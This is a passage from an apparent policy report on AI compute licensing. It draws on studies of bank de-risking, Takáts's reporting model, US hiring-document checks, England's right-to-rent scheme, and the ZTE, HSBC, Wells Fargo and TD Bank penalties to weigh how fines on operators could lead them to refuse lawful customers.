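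Borchert and colleagues asked local banks why they had lost correspondent accounts. Of 91 banks in 28 economies, 37 percent said the main reason was too little business to justify the extra checks, and 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement. Only 3 percent said their customers wanted fewer of these services. The banks may not have known their correspondents' real reasons, but they were well placed to know whether their own customers' demand had dropped.

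#### What happened to exporters

The same study measured the harm to customers. It followed 23,751 exporting firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey, and compared firms in towns where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent bank with similar firms in towns where none had. A firm's chance of exporting fell by 3.8 percentage points in the year of the loss and by 35.2 points after four years. Export revenue was 53 percent lower after two years. Firms replaced some of the lost revenue with domestic sales, but employment was still 11.8 percent lower after four years.

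Under the main method, exports in the two groups of towns followed similar paths before the losses. A second method showed small differences, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size. The comparison measures the effect of a town's banks losing a correspondent for any reason, and it can't show that a fine caused the loss.

Most of these exporters had done nothing to make a bank suspicious. The correspondent bank had assessed the risk of dealing with their local bank or its country. *Broken Relationships*, a later version of the study by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports that small and medium-sized firms suffered especially large export losses and that some firms closed.

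### Accounts and branches near the Mexican border

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, surveyed 406 banks about account closures from 2014 to 2016 for its report *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018). The sample included all 115 banks that operated near the Mexican border. The response rate was 46.5 percent.

An estimated 80 percent of the border banks had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. These closures alone are not evidence of de-risking, because banks are legally expected to drop some suspicious customers. But 80 percent had also restricted or refused accounts for certain types of business because those customers drew more attention from regulators. One bank stayed out of a border town because a penalty for compliance failures there could have been high enough to close the whole bank. Another said many banks had stopped serving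 cross-border businesses after a large enforcement action, which GAO identifies as the one against HSBC.

These percentages are shares of banks, not of customers. Among the banks that supplied figures for 2016, two very large ones closed most of the accounts, and those closures were less than half a percent of the two banks' total accounts. Losing an account could still be serious for a customer. A produce trader in Nogales, Arizona, lost hers because of the amounts her Mexican affiliate was depositing, and needed almost seven months to open another.

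GAO also built a statistical model of branch closures in every US county that had a bank. One of its measures of money-laundering risk was the suspicious activity reports that banks file with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. A county with 200 reports per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the next year than a county with none. But the most urban counties were 22 points more likely to lose one than the most rural, possibly because their residents had switched to mobile banking. Six of ten border banks told GAO that anti-money-laundering compliance had not been a factor in their branch closures.

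More reports can mean more compliance work, more laundering, or both, so GAO said its model could not isolate the effect of the rules. Its survey is better evidence of banks' motives, because banks had little reason to tell a government auditor that they were refusing customers to please their regulators.

### Low profit and fear of fines

Profitability is the main factor in de-risking, according to U.S. Treasury's *Fact Sheet Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* (2023). The fact sheet lists smaller money-transfer firms, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments as the customers with the worst problems. Treasury officials had consulted more than three dozen organisations, according to a speech (U.S. Treasury, 2023). Consultation is a reasonable way to collect explanations but a poor way to measure their importance. The title of Consumer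 Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation but Lists Steps that Treasury Can* (2023) criticises the strategy on this point.

The Treasury's finding is also less of an alternative to the fines than it seems. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department Publishes Its First De-Risking Strategy* notes that its "profitability" includes the cost of compliance. If M is the profit before compliance costs and c is the cost of checking the customer, the first section's test for serving a customer becomes

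M > c + q × F

A higher fine raises q × F directly. It also raises c, because the bank hires more staff and checks customers more often. A bank can then truthfully say that it closed an account for losing money, even though the account was profitable before the fines went up. A bank drops its least profitable customers, and penalties affect how many it drops. None of these studies measures how many accounts would have stayed open if F had been lower.

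### How too large a fine makes reports useless

Before closing an account, a bank can report its suspicions and leave the government to investigate. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how fines affect these reports. It assumes that the government fines a bank for failing to report a launderer but not for reporting an honest customer.

This example applies his formulas to invented numbers. A bank handles 100,000 transfers, 2,000 of them laundering. Its monitoring correctly classifies 90 percent of both laundering and honest transfers, so it flags 1,800 laundering transfers and 9,800 honest ones. About 16 percent of the flagged transfers are laundering, compared with 0.23 percent of the unflagged ones.

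If the bank reports only the transfers it flags, the government knows which transfers to focus on. In the model, the government adjusts its effort to the likelihood of laundering, so if it uncovers the truth about half of the reported transfers, it does so for only 0.73 percent of the unreported ones.

The bank must then decide whether to report a transfer that it did not flag. The chance that this transfer is laundering and that the government finds out is 0.23 percent × 0.73 percent, or about 1 in 61,000. If a report takes $100 of staff time, reporting costs less than the expected fine once the fine exceeds 61,000 × $100, or about $6.1 million. Above that level, the bank reports all 100,000 transfers.

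The government can no longer tell the 11,600 flagged transfers from the rest, because the reports are too short to convey how suspicious the bank was. It spreads its investigators evenly and uncovers the truth about 6.4 percent of everything:

| Fine for an unreported launderer | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Monitors nothing | 0 | 129 |
| $1 million | Monitors and reports what it flags | 11,600 | 901 |
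| $10 million | Monitors and reports everything | 100,000 | 129 |

The largest fine leads to no more prosecutions than no fine at all, and society also pays for the monitoring and paperwork. A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $20 per transfer, the bank will keep monitoring and reporting the transfers it flags only if the fine is at least about $241,000.

#### Lower fines and a fee for each report

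Takáts first proposes lowering the fine until the bank again reports only transactions it suspects. He also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well, which would work like a safe harbour.

His third remedy is to charge banks for each report. In the example, a $100 fee doubles the cost of reporting, and the fine that would make the bank report everything rises to about $12.1 million. The minimum useful fine rises only to about $329,000, so the government has a wider range of fines to choose from. It could return the fees to the banks as a group, because the fees are meant to discourage pointless reports, not to raise money.

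He also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government investigates more, including transfers that nobody reported. A bank that fails to report a suspicious transfer is then more likely to be caught, so the same fine is a stronger deterrent. Applied to AI, this would mean that regulators inspect more when a kind of training run is more dangerous, but don't automatically raise the penalty for operators.

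#### Reports filed and reports used

Takáts's 2006 draft compared the model with American data. FinCEN's fines for reporting failures rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions with money laundering as the main charge peaked in 1999 and then declined.

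That evidence fits the model but covers only a few years, which include the September 2001 attacks. Investigators looking for terrorists' money may have used reports in cases that never led to a money-laundering charge.

Volumes have since grown to about 4.6 million reports from all types of institution in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2017, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4 percent of its reports, according to a survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, their trade group. Banks want lighter reporting duties, so the group had an interest in a low figure. The figure may also understate how often reports are used, because investigators search old reports when they already have a suspect, and the bank may never hear about it.

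*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) reports a different result for Italy. It compares banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had none. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible because inspectors can read a bank's files and check whether its reports have substance, while a fine for a missed launderer punishes only a failure to report. Together, the findings favour inspections over very large fines.

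Reports about AI training could stay more useful than bank reports because an operator can attach the number of chips, the hours and the usage logs, which the authority could use to rank the reports itself. But Takáts assumes the bank is honest and earns nothing from the transfer. An operator with $10 million in profit at stake has a reason to stay silent, so its penalty also has to outweigh that profit.

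#### From a report to a closed account

Unlike the bank in the model, real banks can turn customers away, and they often do so after reporting them for suspicious activity. Among border banks that had closed accounts over money-laundering risk, 93 percent had done so because they had filed reports on the accounts. Three of the 19 banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, which ranged from one to four. Some banks also admitted filing reports on activity they did not think was suspicious, to avoid criticism from examiners, so a customer could lose an account because of such reports.

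A licensing law could require an operator to report a doubtful rental but forbid it to end the rental just because it had made the report. The authority would decide whether the customer had to stop.

### What governments have tried

#### Reassurance

American regulators have repeatedly told banks that they do not expect perfection. According to Takáts, the agency that supervises national banks deliberately leaked a memo in 2005 in which it stressed that it had no "zero tolerance" policy. In August 2016, the Treasury and the banking regulators said in a fact sheet that banks corrected about 95 percent of compliance deficiencies without penalty.

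The fact sheet seems not to have convinced banks. GAO quotes a Treasury official who observed in 2015 that banks saw the standards differently from how supervisors described them. The number of active correspondents fell by 4.1 percent in 2017, the year after the fact sheet, compared with an average of about 2.4 percent a year since 2011. It fell by another 4 percent in 2020. Even if a bank knows that 95 percent of deficiencies go unpunished, it still has to worry about the other 5 percent, particularly when the decision to penalize is made by a prosecutor who did not sign the fact sheet.

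#### A right to an account

A 2014 European Union directive gives consumers legally resident in the EU a right to a basic payment account. A bank can't refuse a customer for being unprofitable, but it must refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering law. The directive doesn't cover companies, but France lets a company that has been refused an account ask the central bank to choose a bank that must open one for it.

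This remedy addresses the refusal directly, so it helps people who know about the right and use it. But it leaves the bank's potential fine unchanged, and a bank forced to accept a customer may look for the first reason to close the account. The remedy also guarantees only basic services and does not require any bank to act as a correspondent for another.

The licensing authority could assign a refused compute customer to an operator in the same way. Because the operator would be forced to take the customer, the authority would need to protect the operator from liability for that customer, as long as it kept making the required checks.

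#### The American campaign against "debanking"

In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", meaning refusals based on customers' politics, religion or lawful business. The order directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk" in supervision and to look for banks that had refused customers on these grounds. In December 2025 the supervisor of national banks reported that the nine largest had all restricted services to some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, including oil, firearms and digital assets.

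Banks did change their written policies. For example, Citigroup dropped its restrictions on firearms sellers in June 2025, when the administration was already pressing banks over such restrictions. That pressure could also affect ordinary accounts, because about 68 percent of the border banks that closed accounts cited the reputation of that type of customer as a reason.

But the order did not lower the fines for laundering, and a bank that drops a money-transfer shop for fear of one does not need to cite reputation as a reason. FinCEN eased the reporting burden a little in October 2025, when it confirmed that banks need not file a suspicious activity report merely because a transaction is close to $10,000, or document every decision not to file one. According to the Federal Register, it also postponed until 2028 a rule requiring many investment advisers to file these reports. These steps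 should reduce pointless reports, but the studies above use data from before 2025 and can't show whether banks have reopened accounts.

Of the three approaches, the right to an account has the clearest effect, because it can force a bank to accept a particular customer. The debanking campaign changed policies that regulators could read and publicly criticise. Reassurance alone seems to have done little.

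None of them deals well with a customer that almost every bank refuses. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* gives the example of Somali-American money-transfer firms and argues that such cases may be a more serious public policy problem than ordinary de-risking. Each bank can defend its own decision, but together the refusals can cut off families in Somalia from the relatives' wages they depend on.

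### Who would be refused compute first

The risk to small customers depends largely on where a licensing law sets its threshold. To reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, a customer would need about 33,000 of the chips described in the first section for 90 days, at a cost of more than $140 million. Few universities or start-ups could place such an order, so an operator could serve most of them without checking for a licence.

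If legislators chose a threshold as low as the one in the November 2026 export rule, about 758 H100s, many more customers would need checks. This table applies the rental price and profit margin from the earlier examples to both sizes of order, and assumes that a check costs $50,000 and that a mistake could cost the operator $1 billion:

| | 40,000 chips for 90 days | 758 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
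| Rent | $173 million | $3.3 million |
| Profit before the check | $10 million | $190,000 |
| Share of profit spent on the check | 0.5% | 26% |
| Risk at which the operator refuses, after paying for the check | 1% | 0.014% |

The smaller customer must be about 70 times safer than the larger one to be worth serving. It could probably do less damage with its chips, so a penalty proportional to the size of the training run would remove much of this difference.

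New companies would be among the first to lose access to compute. They have no accounts, past rentals or well-known investors for an operator to check, and the shell company in the first section looked much the same on paper. New companies that are refused also can't build the history that would get them accepted later.

Foreign customers would face similar trouble, especially those from small or poorly governed countries. An operator may have to learn how an unfamiliar company register works to fill a single order, and refusing all customers from that country is cheaper. The correspondent-banking figures show this pattern. The chip sellers that reportedly refused neoclouds with any Chinese customers in November 2026 were also sorting customers by country.

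Academic customers most resemble the charities on the Treasury's list. A university is easy to identify, so an operator is unlikely to mistake it for a shell company. But the university may get a discount that leaves the operator little profit, and dozens of researchers and visiting students may share its account. The operator would have to trust the university to know what they were all running.

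Small resellers may be the most likely to be dropped, because the operator can't see their customers, just as a bank can't see the customers of a money-transfer shop or a foreign bank. An operator that drops a reseller may cut off hundreds of small firms without assessing any of them, as happened to exporters whose local banks lost their correspondent banks.

A legislature could help all these customers by having the licensing authority verify the identity and ownership of each company or university once and issue a certificate that every operator had to accept. Operators would still compare declared use with actual use, but a start-up ordering 758 chips would no longer need a separate $50,000 investigation by every operator it approached.

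## Employers and landlords who must check permits

Since November 1986, American employers have had to check that everyone they hire is allowed to work in the United States. Landlords across England have had to check their tenants' right to rent since February 2016. Both look for a permission that the government either has or hasn't given, as a compute operator would with an AI licence, whereas a bank has to judge whether a customer might be a criminal. Researchers in both countries have tested whether the checks led employers and landlords to turn away lawful applicants.

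### Papers that look genuine

The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 made it illegal to knowingly hire someone who has no right to work. Employers must examine documents from each new employee, including citizens, record them on Form I-9 and keep the form for inspectors. In 1990 workers could choose from 17 documents, including a passport, a Social Security card and a Native American tribal document.

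An employer has checked a document adequately if it "reasonably appears on its face to be genuine", and need not ask for another, according to the statute as reproduced by CustomsMobile. An employer that follows the procedure in good faith has a defence against a charge of knowingly hiring an unauthorised worker, according to FindLaw's *Good faith defense*. The government can rebut the defence, for instance by proving that the employer knew the card was fake.

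An employer that skips the form commits a separate violation, which is much easier to prove. By September 1989 the immigration service had issued notices for about 3,500 violations involving unauthorised workers and about 36,000 involving incomplete forms. These figures support the earlier suggestion to penalise operators simply for failing to look up a licence.

Chan Robles' *8 C.F.R. Part 1274a* lets officials infer that an employer knew a worker was unauthorised from a missing form or from information the employer already had, but not from the worker's foreign appearance or accent. A licensing law could also bar officials from inferring knowledge from certain facts, such as the nationality of a customer's staff. Operators would then have less reason to fear that serving a foreign research group would later count against them.

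### Penalties on both sides

Congress worried that employers would protect themselves by refusing to hire anyone who seemed foreign. The 1986 act therefore bars employers with four or more workers from discriminating against authorised workers because of their national origin or citizenship status. Later amendments also bar employers from demanding extra documents, or rejecting ones that look genuine, in order to discriminate.

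The government still enforces these rules. The Justice Department's *Settlements and lawsuits* lists a June 2026 settlement with Whirlpool, which had required non-citizens at a site in Iowa to provide unnecessary documents. Another firm, Creative Team, paid $4,730, the maximum civil penalty in its case. In 2014 an employer agreed to pay over $88,000 in penalties and almost $120,000 in back pay to two workers, according to the Justice Department. The employer had demanded particular documents from foreign-born workers while letting US-born workers choose which documents to provide.

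### The 1990 study

Congress told the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, to find out whether the act was causing discrimination. If GAO found a widespread pattern, Congress could use a fast-track procedure to repeal the penalties for employers.

For GAO's *Immigration Reform* (1990), investigators sent questionnaires to 9,491 employers. About a third had closed, had no employees or did their hiring elsewhere. Of the remaining 6,317, 69 percent sent usable answers. The survey was anonymous and avoided the word "discrimination". It asked whether employers had begun certain practices because of their understanding of the law. GAO used the answers to estimate the totals for 4.6 million employers:

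| Practice that employers linked to the law | Employers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing applicants because of foreign appearance or accent | 227,000 | 5% |
| Checking only people who looked or sounded foreign | 346,000 | 8% |
| Hiring only people born in the US, or refusing temporary work documents | 666,000 | 14% |
| At least one of these | 891,000 | 19% |

GAO's official finding was that the law had caused a widespread pattern of discrimination. It based this finding on the first two practices, which together involved 10 percent of employers.

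It also worked with the Urban Institute to test employers directly. Pairs of young men applied for 360 entry-level jobs in Chicago and San Diego. One man in each pair was Hispanic with a foreign accent and the other was "Anglo" without one. The researchers matched them on education, work experience and how well they spoke, and all claimed to be citizens if asked. The Hispanic applicant did worse in 31 percent of the tests and the Anglo applicant in 11 percent. Anglo applicants received 129 job offers and Hispanic applicants 85. At one lunch company, the manager told the Hispanic applicant that the job was filled, then offered it to the Anglo applicant two hours later after a three-minute interview.

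These tests found discrimination but can't show how much of it the law caused, because nobody had run the same tests before 1986. GAO asked employers about the cause in its survey, but some may have blamed the law for practices that predated it, or exaggerated in the hope of getting it repealed. Others may have hidden what they did, and GAO counted anyone who skipped a question as not discriminating.

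Two other measures showed no effect. State employment offices in Florida, Illinois and Texas placed minority workers at about the same rates after the act as before, and the main federal agency for job discrimination did not receive significantly more complaints about national origin. GAO considered both measures insensitive, partly because many rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected. The study is good evidence that the law made some employers discriminate, but it can't show how many lawful workers lost jobs as a result.

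### The right to rent

Britain's Immigration Act 2014 penalises landlords who let homes to people without the right to rent. The maximum penalty was £3,000 during the court case described below, and the government has since raised it to £20,000 per occupier for repeat breaches. Landlords avoid the penalty if they checked and copied the required documents before the tenancy began. Since 2016, landlords who know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that an occupier has no right to rent can also go to prison for up to five years.

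The High Court's judgment in *R (Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants) v Secretary of State* (2019) quotes officials' 2013 warning that "heavier penalties may provoke discrimination" against people whom landlords took to be foreign.

#### Tests with invented tenants

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, sent landlords enquiries from invented tenants who all had the right to rent. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Joint Council)* (2020) describes the results, which are clearest when the tenants are compared in pairs:

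| Tenants | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peter and Harinder | Their names; both had British passports | No significant difference |
| Harinder and Ramesh | Ramesh was a settled migrant with a different document | Landlords favoured Harinder |
| Colin and Parimal, 2017 | Their names; both were British without passports | No significant difference |
| Colin and Parimal, 2018 | The same | Landlords favoured Colin |

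In the 2018 test, 25 percent of the landlords who gave Colin a positive or neutral reply rejected or ignored Parimal, while 8 percent did the reverse. An unfamiliar name seemed to matter when neither tenant had a passport, but had no detectable effect when both did. This suggests landlords guess from a person's name when the documents leave them in doubt.

The tests covered only landlords' first replies. Colin and Parimal offered "other ID" without saying clearly what it was, which may have put some landlords off. The charity also had no results from before the scheme to compare these with.

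The Home Office's *Evaluation of the Right to Rent scheme* compared the West Midlands, where the scheme began in 2014, with an area that didn't yet have it. White testers received more replies and ethnic-minority testers were offered more viewings, but final outcomes were similar in both areas. A second official evaluation, *Right to Rent scheme*, found some clearly racist attitudes but no statistically significant evidence that the scheme had caused systematic race discrimination. The charity's lawyers objected that the first study tested for bias by ethnicity, whereas landlords were mainly trying to avoid foreigners.

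#### What the courts made of the evidence

The charity asked the High Court to declare the scheme incompatible with human-rights law, and in March 2019 the judge did so. He relied on the consistent results of the tests and surveys to find that the scheme was causing landlords to discriminate. He thought the scheme had done little or nothing to control immigration, and that its benefits could not have outweighed the discrimination anyway.

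The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in April 2020, but accepted that some landlords discriminated and that there would have been less discrimination without the scheme. Lord Justice Hickinbottom, who gave the main judgment, held that the scheme was justified because courts should defer heavily to Parliament on social policy. Lord Justice Davis thought the link between the law and the landlords' conduct was too weak for the claim to succeed at all.

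Hickinbottom was also more sceptical about the scale of discrimination. In surveys by a landlords' association, 42 to 44 percent of landlords said they were less likely to consider tenants without British passports, but only 5 to 6 percent had refused an application because of the checks. He treated the lower figure as the best evidence of actual discrimination. However, it may include refusals of tenants who had no right to rent, and it leaves out people whose emails landlords never answered.

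He reasoned that even if nearly half of landlords discriminated, the worst-affected tenants would on average need no more than twice as long to find a home. This is less reassuring for AI developers, because Britain has about two million private landlords but only a few companies can supply 40,000 chips. If one of those companies has concerns about a customer, the others probably will too.

### Did anything change the checkers' behaviour?

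None of these studies changed one part of the rules while keeping the rest the same, so they can't show which remedy works best.

#### Fines for wrongful refusal

American employers reported discriminating even though the 1986 act prohibited it. By September 1989, the immigration service had assessed about $17 million in fines under the hiring rules. The office enforcing the ban on discrimination had received 708 complaints by the end of October and had obtained fines from four employers. Employers therefore had more reason to fear being penalized for hiring an unauthorized worker than for rejecting an authorized one.

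A refused developer would at least know it had been refused, and could afford a lawyer. But an operator could say it had no spare chips, which would be hard to disprove during a shortage.

To see how large the penalty would have to be, let D be the penalty for wrongful refusal and r the chance that a refusal brings one. The first section's test for serving a customer becomes

M + r × D > q × F

An operator that expects $10 million in profit (M) from a customer but faces a 1.5 percent risk (q) of a $1 billion loss (F) will refuse the customer, because the expected loss is $15 million. A $100 million penalty for wrongful refusal would reverse that decision if one refusal in ten led to the penalty, since serving the customer would then be worth $20 million, made up of $10 million in profit and $10 million in avoided expected penalties. If only one refusal in a hundred led to the penalty, serving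 the customer would be worth $11 million and the operator would still refuse.

This penalty would also push operators to accept suspicious customers, because they can't tell in advance which refusals a court would call wrongful.

#### Clearer documents

About 78 percent of employers told GAO they wanted fewer documents or some other improvement to the system. Those who reported discriminating were more likely to want changes, which suggests that some had acted out of uncertainty, though they may also have been looking for an excuse. GAO's *IRCA Anti-Discrimination Amendments of 1990* (June 1990) noted that a bill against discrimination would not improve the document checks.

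Employers had good reason to distrust the papers. Inspectors examined 110 immigration cards that unauthorised workers had used and judged 96 percent counterfeit. The share of counterfeits among all job applicants' cards must have been far lower, but employers could not tell which cards were fake.

#### Electronic confirmation

The US government runs E-Verify, which compares a new employee's details with official databases. If the system confirms that the worker is authorised to work, the law presumes that the employer did not knowingly hire someone unauthorised.

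Westat, a research company that evaluated E-Verify for the government, estimated in 2009 that about 700 of every 100,000 checks wrongly cast doubt on an authorised worker. About 6,200 involved unauthorised workers, and the system confirmed roughly 3,300 of them (54 percent), mainly because they had used another person's real number, which the database can't detect as it can an invented one.

False alarms were about 20 times as common for foreign-born workers as for those born in the United States. Although these errors are rare overall, they give an employer that wants to avoid delays a reason to prefer workers born in the United States. These figures measure the system's accuracy and can't show whether employers who used it discriminated less.

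### Confirmation as a safe harbour

The best argument for state confirmation is that it directly addresses the checker's uncertainty. If the licensing authority confirms a customer's licence, and that confirmation protects the operator, the operator has little reason to guess from the customer's name, age or country. In the formula, q falls for licensed customers without making it any safer to serve unlicensed ones.

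An AI licensing authority could also stop customers from using borrowed identities more easily than E-Verify does, because it would issue far fewer licences. The operator would submit the licence number, the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates. The authority would use contact details it already had to ask the licence holder whether they had placed the order. A dated confirmation would protect the operator unless the operator knew something was wrong. The operator could still refuse a customer that couldn't pay, but it would have to accept the confirmation as proof of the licence.

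The licensing authority might be slow to answer an operator's query. When a tenant's documents are with the Home Office, an English landlord can check the tenant's status online and may go ahead with the tenancy if no reply comes within 48 hours. This protects tenants from official delays. If the same rule applied to AI, a backlog could let an unlicensed training run begin, but treating silence as a refusal would let a slow authority block lawful runs. A 90-day run leaves time for a compromise in which the operator could start after 48 hours with full protection from liability, but would have to stop the customer from copying the model until the authority replied.

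### The customer who claims to need no licence

Employers and landlords are supposed to check everyone, so even citizens have to prove that they don't need an immigration permit. Of 222 arrested workers who had completed the American form but had no right to work, only 12 had claimed to be citizens, while 127 had claimed permanent residence.

Most compute customers would not need an AI licence and would have no document to prove that they were exempt. The shell company could again say that its 40,000 chips were for running an existing model. The authority would correctly tell the operator that the company had no licence, but it would say the same about an honest company doing exactly what it had declared. A document check also could not detect a developer that had split its training among several operators.

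The authority could issue exemption certificates for large orders, but it would have to base them on what customers say they plan to do. The safe harbour would therefore still need the monthly comparison of declared and actual use for these customers. It would also need the comparison for licensed customers, since a company with permission for one training run could use the chips for a larger one.

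## ZTE and the penalty of losing permission to operate

A government could require large compute operators to hold their own permits, and could withdraw the permit of an operator that hosts an unlicensed training run. Few fines cost as much as a shutdown, so the threat should make operators careful if they believe it. In 2018 the United States carried out a similar threat against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and lifted the ban after 89 days.

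### The ban on ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations of US export rules. It had used American equipment to build networks in Iran and had illegally shipped telecoms equipment to North Korea. Of the violations, 96 came from its efforts to obstruct the investigation. ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million for seven years. BIS also suspended a seven-year denial order, which would have cut ZTE off from American goods and technology. To keep both suspended, ZTE had to obey the export rules, submit six audit reports and answer BIS's questions truthfully.

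ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for details of their pay and bonuses. According to the BIS *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), ZTE didn't send the promised letters of reprimand until about a month after this request. All but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

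ZTE admitted the false statements in March and asked for time to investigate. It argued that it would not have risked a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending reprimands and cutting bonuses. BIS answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. In early 2016, for instance, a team of employees had destroyed and hidden records to keep them from the company's own lawyers. BIS also reasoned that ZTE had already paid $892 million without becoming truthful, so another $300 million was unlikely to change its behaviour. BIS activated the denial order on 15 April 2018.

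The order barred anyone from exporting American-controlled goods to ZTE, financing its purchases of them or repairing the ones it had. Meyer (2018) reported in *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations* that the company told investors on 9 May that its main operations had ceased. It still had enough cash, according to *ZTE announces its major operating activities have ceased* (2018), but it couldn't build phones and networks without American parts.

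#### The reversal

Four days later, President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". He gave his reason: "Too many jobs in China lost". The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) notes that US law enforcement and intelligence officials had advised against this. The United States was negotiating a trade deal with China at the time.

In June ZTE accepted a new settlement. It paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which BIS could collect if ZTE broke the terms. It also had to replace its entire board and senior leadership and take on an outside compliance coordinator, who the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) said would have "unprecedented access across the company". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban on 13 July, but left in place a new ten-year denial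 order against the company, which was suspended.

The Senate tried to restore the ban in a defence bill that it passed by 85 votes to 10, according to *US Senate votes to reimpose ban on China's ZTE, shares plunge* (2018). Negotiators from both chambers dropped the provision in July. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018) described this as agreeing to a key Chinese demand in the trade dispute.

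The ban gave BIS a great deal of bargaining power. ZTE accepted terms that the 2017 settlement had not included, among them new management and an outsider with access to the whole company. But the threat of a ban had not deterred ZTE. It sent one of its false letters in July 2017, when the suspended ban was already in place. Its managers may not have believed the threat, or the people who approved the bonuses may not have thought about it.

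Anyone threatened with a similar ban now also knows how quickly the president reversed ZTE's. In Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018), Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, insisted, "We still retain the power to shut them down again". He may have been right, since the suspended order runs until 2028. The Standard's *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US*, a Reuters report from December 2025, cites unnamed sources saying that the Commerce Department was reviewing whether alleged bribery by ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement. According to the report, officials were working towards another payment of more than $1 billion, with the ban as the alternative if talks failed.

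A supply ban is also weaker against a company that can find other suppliers. An analyst quoted in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026) says Huawei has survived years of US sanctions and kept growing. A cloud provider that lost access to new Nvidia chips could keep renting out the chips it already had. Withdrawing its permit would be a harsher penalty, because the provider would have to switch those off too.

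### Firms that others depend on

ZTE's shutdown mostly hurt ZTE, its workers, its suppliers and the phone companies that used its equipment. Governments hesitate much more to shut down a firm when millions of customers rely on it.

HSBC might have been convicted in 2012 instead of reaching the $1.9 billion settlement that frightened other banks into closing accounts. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct the decision to settle. In September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended seeking a guilty plea. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said a conviction would require it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's US charter, the bank's permission to operate. British regulators warned that even the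 threat of revocation could cause a "global financial disaster".

In November Attorney General Eric Holder offered HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement instead. He presented it as "take-it-or-leave-it", with a deadline a week away. HSBC negotiated for another month and got better terms. The first draft said a failing compliance score would cancel an executive's bonus for the year, but the final version covered only senior executives and said a failing score "could" cancel the bonus.

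The emails give Treasury officials' secondhand account of the Justice Department's reasoning, and the committee majority's staff had a political interest in embarrassing the other party's administration. But Holder himself told senators in March 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. Two months later he said, "Banks are not too big to jail." A Treasury official testified that his department could not give prosecutors a meaningful estimate of how a criminal case would affect the financial system, so the feared damage may have been exaggerated.

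Prosecutors had in mind the earlier collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees worldwide. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Clients had begun leaving after the indictment, and the conviction ended its right to audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were wrong, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

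Andersen may be an unusual case, because accounting firms depend on their reputation for honesty and on a licence that a conviction can end. Gabriel Markoff's 2013 law review article found no publicly traded company that failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. TD Bank's US units pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in 2024 and remained open. A training law could likewise let courts convict an operator without automatically cancelling its permit. The authority would then decide separately what the operator may still do.

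### How a growth cap works

Regulators can stop a bank from growing instead of closing it. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets at $1.95 trillion, after employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank could keep serving its existing customers, but it couldn't expand with the economy or keep up with its rivals. Banking Dive reported a Wolfe Research estimate that the cap had cost the bank $540 billion in deposit growth. If the bank would have earned 1 percent a year on those deposits, the cap was costing its owners $5.4 billion a year.

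To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and have outsiders review the changes. The Federal Reserve lifted it in June 2025, after more than seven years (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The cap lasted about 30 times as long as the ZTE ban. Regulators could keep it in place because few people outside the bank needed it to end.

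The cap didn't guarantee good behaviour while it was in place. A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists other actions against Wells Fargo, including a $35 million fine over its treatment of investment clients. A cap gives a bank a strong reason to satisfy the regulator that imposed it, but other parts of the business can still break other rules.

TD Bank received a harsher version of this penalty in October 2024. The OCC (2024) fined it $450 million for failures in its money-laundering controls, as part of penalties totalling more than $3 billion, and capped its US assets at $434 billion. If TD misses its deadlines for fixing the problems, the OCC can make it reduce those assets by up to 7 percent, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year of delay, according to an OCC (2024) fact sheet. TD also needs the regulator's agreement before it opens a branch or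 enters a new market.

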